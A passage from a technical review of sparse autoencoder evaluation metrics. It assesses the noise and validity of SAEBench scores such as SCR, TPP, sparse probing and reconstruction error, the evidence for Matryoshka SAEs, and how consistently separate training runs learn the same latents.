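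This defence is weaker when the test removes 50 or more latents, because Matryoshka's scores fell there too. Before the audit, Karvonen and colleagues had already found that SAEs for an untrained version of Pythia-1B had higher TPP scores than SAEs for the trained version. They advised against comparing TPP between models, because the classifiers it relies on are less accurate to begin with in the untrained model.

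### Telling similar SAEs apart

To measure how well each metric separates different designs, Chanin divided the spread between the same four SAEs' average scores by the random variation between checkpoints. This ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL's combined score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR's ratio was 3.5 to 3.9 when it removed 20 latents or fewer, so it separated these SAEs better than two of the metrics the audit recommends.

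Researchers often compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four variants of one Matryoshka design, which differed only in whether each training step used one, two, three or four randomly chosen subset sizes in addition to the full SAE. Each variant had three training runs with different random seeds. The audit splits the variation in each score into three parts and calculates how much comes from the choice of variant:

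$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{variant}}{V_{variant} + V_{seed} + V_{checkpoint}}$$

Here $V_{variant}$ is the variance between the variants' averages, $V_{seed}$ is the variance between runs of the same variant, and $V_{checkpoint}$ is the variance within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of 34 scores passed that bar:

| Score | Share from the choice of variant |
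|---|---|
| Share of latents that ever fire | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity of reconstruction and activation | 0.40 |
| Variance explained | 0.39 |
| Squared error | 0.39 |
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 |
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.25 |

The audit calls the first four "core reconstruction metrics", but the first doesn't measure reconstruction and the other three are nearly the same measurement, so their success shouldn't be counted as four independent results. The scores for the effect of replacing the model's activation with its reconstruction did not meet the threshold, at 0.16 for the loss and 0.12 for KL divergence.

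The pass threshold is imperfect. The simulations treated every checkpoint as independent, although checkpoints from one run resemble each other, and steady improvement during a run counts as noise. KL divergence failed even though its rankings of the four variants agreed closely between training runs, with an average correlation of 0.87, while RAVEL's combined score passed with an average correlation of only 0.20. The claim that squared error and sae-probes separated these variants is therefore safer than the claim that exactly seven scores did.

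For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed, the best variant was different in each of the three training runs. Chance alone would produce this result for a given score about 38% of the time, so the count proves little, but it illustrates how a researcher who trains each variant once can get a different winner depending on the run. The metrics also disagreed with one another. The average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the similar variants. Among the similar variants, sparse probing with one latent correlated at −0.4 with sparse probing with ten.

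### Comparing the scores with known features

Testing validity required artificial data, so Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 known features, and trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of L0. The audit added artificial versions of three SAEBench tasks. In the sparse probing version, a classifier has to detect a single feature or a combination, such as feature 17 and feature 1,098 together. In the SCR version, the classifier has to stop relying on one feature and keep using another. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so the audit could not test their validity.

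The yardsticks were MCC, which measures whether decoder directions match true features, and F1, which measures whether latents fire when those features are present. The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs, where 1 means that a metric and a yardstick give the same order:

| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
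| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but it barely distinguishes between SAEs once they are good enough to reach its ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

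SCR with 10 latents removed correlates with the true features about as well as sparse probing does. The main problem reported in the audit at that setting is that a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built the perfect SAE by hand so that each latent exactly matches one of the 4,096 most common features. With 50 latents removed, the correlation turned negative, and with 500 it reached −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

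The artificial tasks may partly explain this. The unwanted concept is always one feature or a choice between two, so a perfect SAE needs to remove only one or two latents, and removing more deletes unrelated information. In a worse SAE, many latents contain a little of the unwanted feature, so more of the removals are useful. But a language model may represent gender through many features, in which case removing 50 latents could be reasonable. Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that the ranking of designs changes when SCR and TPP remove 500 latents, and they based their conclusions on removing 20.

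Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the artificial data. SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features occurred more often. Chanin counts this difference as evidence against SCR, but each version had only five trained SAEs, and a correlation across five SAEs can vary widely by chance. Sparse probing's correlation with MCC was zero on one version, but Chanin attributes this to an irregular relation between MCC and L0 in that version and does not count it against the metric.

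L0 also complicates the main results. In these SAEs, MCC mostly stayed level or rose with L0, while F1 mostly fell. Any metric that rises with L0 would therefore tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. TPP at 500 latents and sparse probing of single features with 16 latents both show this pattern. Researchers comparing designs need to know whether a metric ranks them correctly at the same L0, and correlations across all 35 SAEs don't show that. The audit also relies on a single artificial benchmark, which Chanin co-designed.

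### Steady scores that miss faults

The audit doesn't report how reconstruction error correlates with MCC or F1, although this could be calculated from the same 35 SAEs. The original SynthSAEBench experiments used the same five designs and range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE with five random seeds, and for most SAEs the variance explained differed too little between seeds to see on a plot. Reconstruction error was therefore very precise, but it ranked Matching Pursuit SAEs above Matryoshka SAEs, even though Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features better.

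The four Matryoshka variants may be another example. In all three training runs, squared error was lowest for the variant with one random subset size and rose with two, three and four. Extra subsets tend to reduce absorption but make reconstruction somewhat worse, so this consistent ranking may reflect only how much reconstruction accuracy each variant loses to its subsets. On sae-probes with five latents, the variant with two subset sizes scored best in every run.

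The steadiest task metric has a blind spot too. In another check, Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent still fired on the same text but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 served as a second control:

| SAE | Sparse probing | Sae-probes | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR, 10 latents |
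|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

The probing metrics and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, so they gave the broken SAE the same score as the original. RAVEL and SCR also depend on what the latents add to the reconstruction, and both scores collapsed. Reconstruction error would also catch this fault. Someone who followed the audit's advice to drop SCR and TPP, and then relied on sae-probes alone, would have no check on the decoder. The random SAE scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so even a respectable accuracy may owe little to what an SAE has learned.

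### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

SAEBench's most prominent result was that Matryoshka SAEs led on absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing despite a mediocre tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. The audit casts doubt on two of these five metrics. The lead on sparse probing was small, and when the classifier uses one latent, a gap of less than 0.035 between two SAEs could be noise.

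The lead on SCR is better supported than the audit's advice to avoid the metric suggests. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. The audited SAE scored 0.263 on SCR with 20 latents removed, and 30% of that is 0.079, well above the minimum reliable difference of about 0.031. Karvonen and colleagues also compared the designs at several levels of L0, and a lead that persists across several SAEs is less likely to be noise than one between a single pair. On the artificial data, SCR still correlated positively with MCC with 20 latents removed. TPP provides much weaker support because its noise at 20 latents can exceed the score.

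The clearest evidence for Matryoshka is the absorption score, which Chanin helped implement for SAEBench. The audit didn't include this score, so its noise is unknown. But at an L0 of 40 the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka was 0.44, which is too large to be produced by noise of the size the audit found in other metrics, where the largest standard deviation was 0.06. Evidence from outside SAEBench is mixed. Matryoshka did better on SynthSAEBench in the benchmark's original experiments, but not when Korznikov's team trained the SAEs with different settings.

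Other SAEBench conclusions lose more of their support. The finding that wider SAEs separate concepts less well was based on absorption, SCR and TPP, and now depends mostly on absorption. The finding that TPP favours an L0 above 400 may result more from how TPP works than from the SAEs themselves.

### Agreement between training runs

Some researchers propose checking whether two SAEs trained in the same way learn the same latents, which requires neither labels nor known features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the two SAEs' latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched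 it to the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%, and even across nine training runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Agreement was lower for wider SAEs and those with more active latents, and it increased with longer training. In a 2025 position paper that the audit cites, Xiangchen Song and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize such consistency and propose a score for it called PW-MCC.

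Consistency between training runs can reveal differences that reconstruction error misses. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction had apparently converged but decoder directions from different runs were barely more similar than random ones. Large sets of random directions always contain some similar pairs, so a consistency score needs to be compared with the score for random directions.

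Consistent latents can still be wrong. If absorption gives the lowest loss, every run may learn the same latents with the same gaps, and if L0 is too low, every run may learn the same mixtures. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions share a single set of latents. The proof does not require those latents to match the model's features. SAEs can also agree only because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE had started from the same random seed, which may explain why another team found similar latents in adjacent layers.

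Two SAEs can also disagree without either having failed. If a model had 16,384 equally important features and two SAEs each recovered a random 4,096 of them perfectly, they would share only about a quarter of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found that shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared ones also had clear explanations, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. According to Ghosh and colleagues, later work found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small groups of directions that do recur between runs. If so, different runs may recover the same subspace but divide it into different latents.

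The choice of criterion can change which design looks best. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, although SAEBench had ranked ReLU last on most of its tasks.

### Newer evaluations

Researchers still use SCR and TPP despite criticism of these metrics. Ghosh and colleagues reported both in October 2026 and found that neither improved consistently with more training data.

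Another benchmark from that month starts by defining what a set of latents should achieve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose five criteria: each latent represents one concept, no two latents represent the same concept, every concept has a latent, no latent is dead, and few latents are active at once. They also object to averages that give every latent equal weight, as Google DeepMind's team had. They measure a latent's dominance on an input by its share of the total activity:

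$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Across the SAEs tested, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates. Dominance also tended to be higher in SAEs with a lower L0, including for 17 of 18 combinations of width and design on GPT-2 small. Some of a sparser SAE's low L0 may therefore come from a few broad latents that account for more of the activity.

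Zhang and Wang keep the older scores among their measurements, using L0 for the number of active latents and reconstruction for whether every concept has a latent. Reconstruction is only a rough proxy for this, since composite latents can also reconstruct perfectly. It is still useful in their benchmark because it would get much worse if the decoder were shuffled, while L0, the number of dead latents and the texts on which each latent fires would stay the same.
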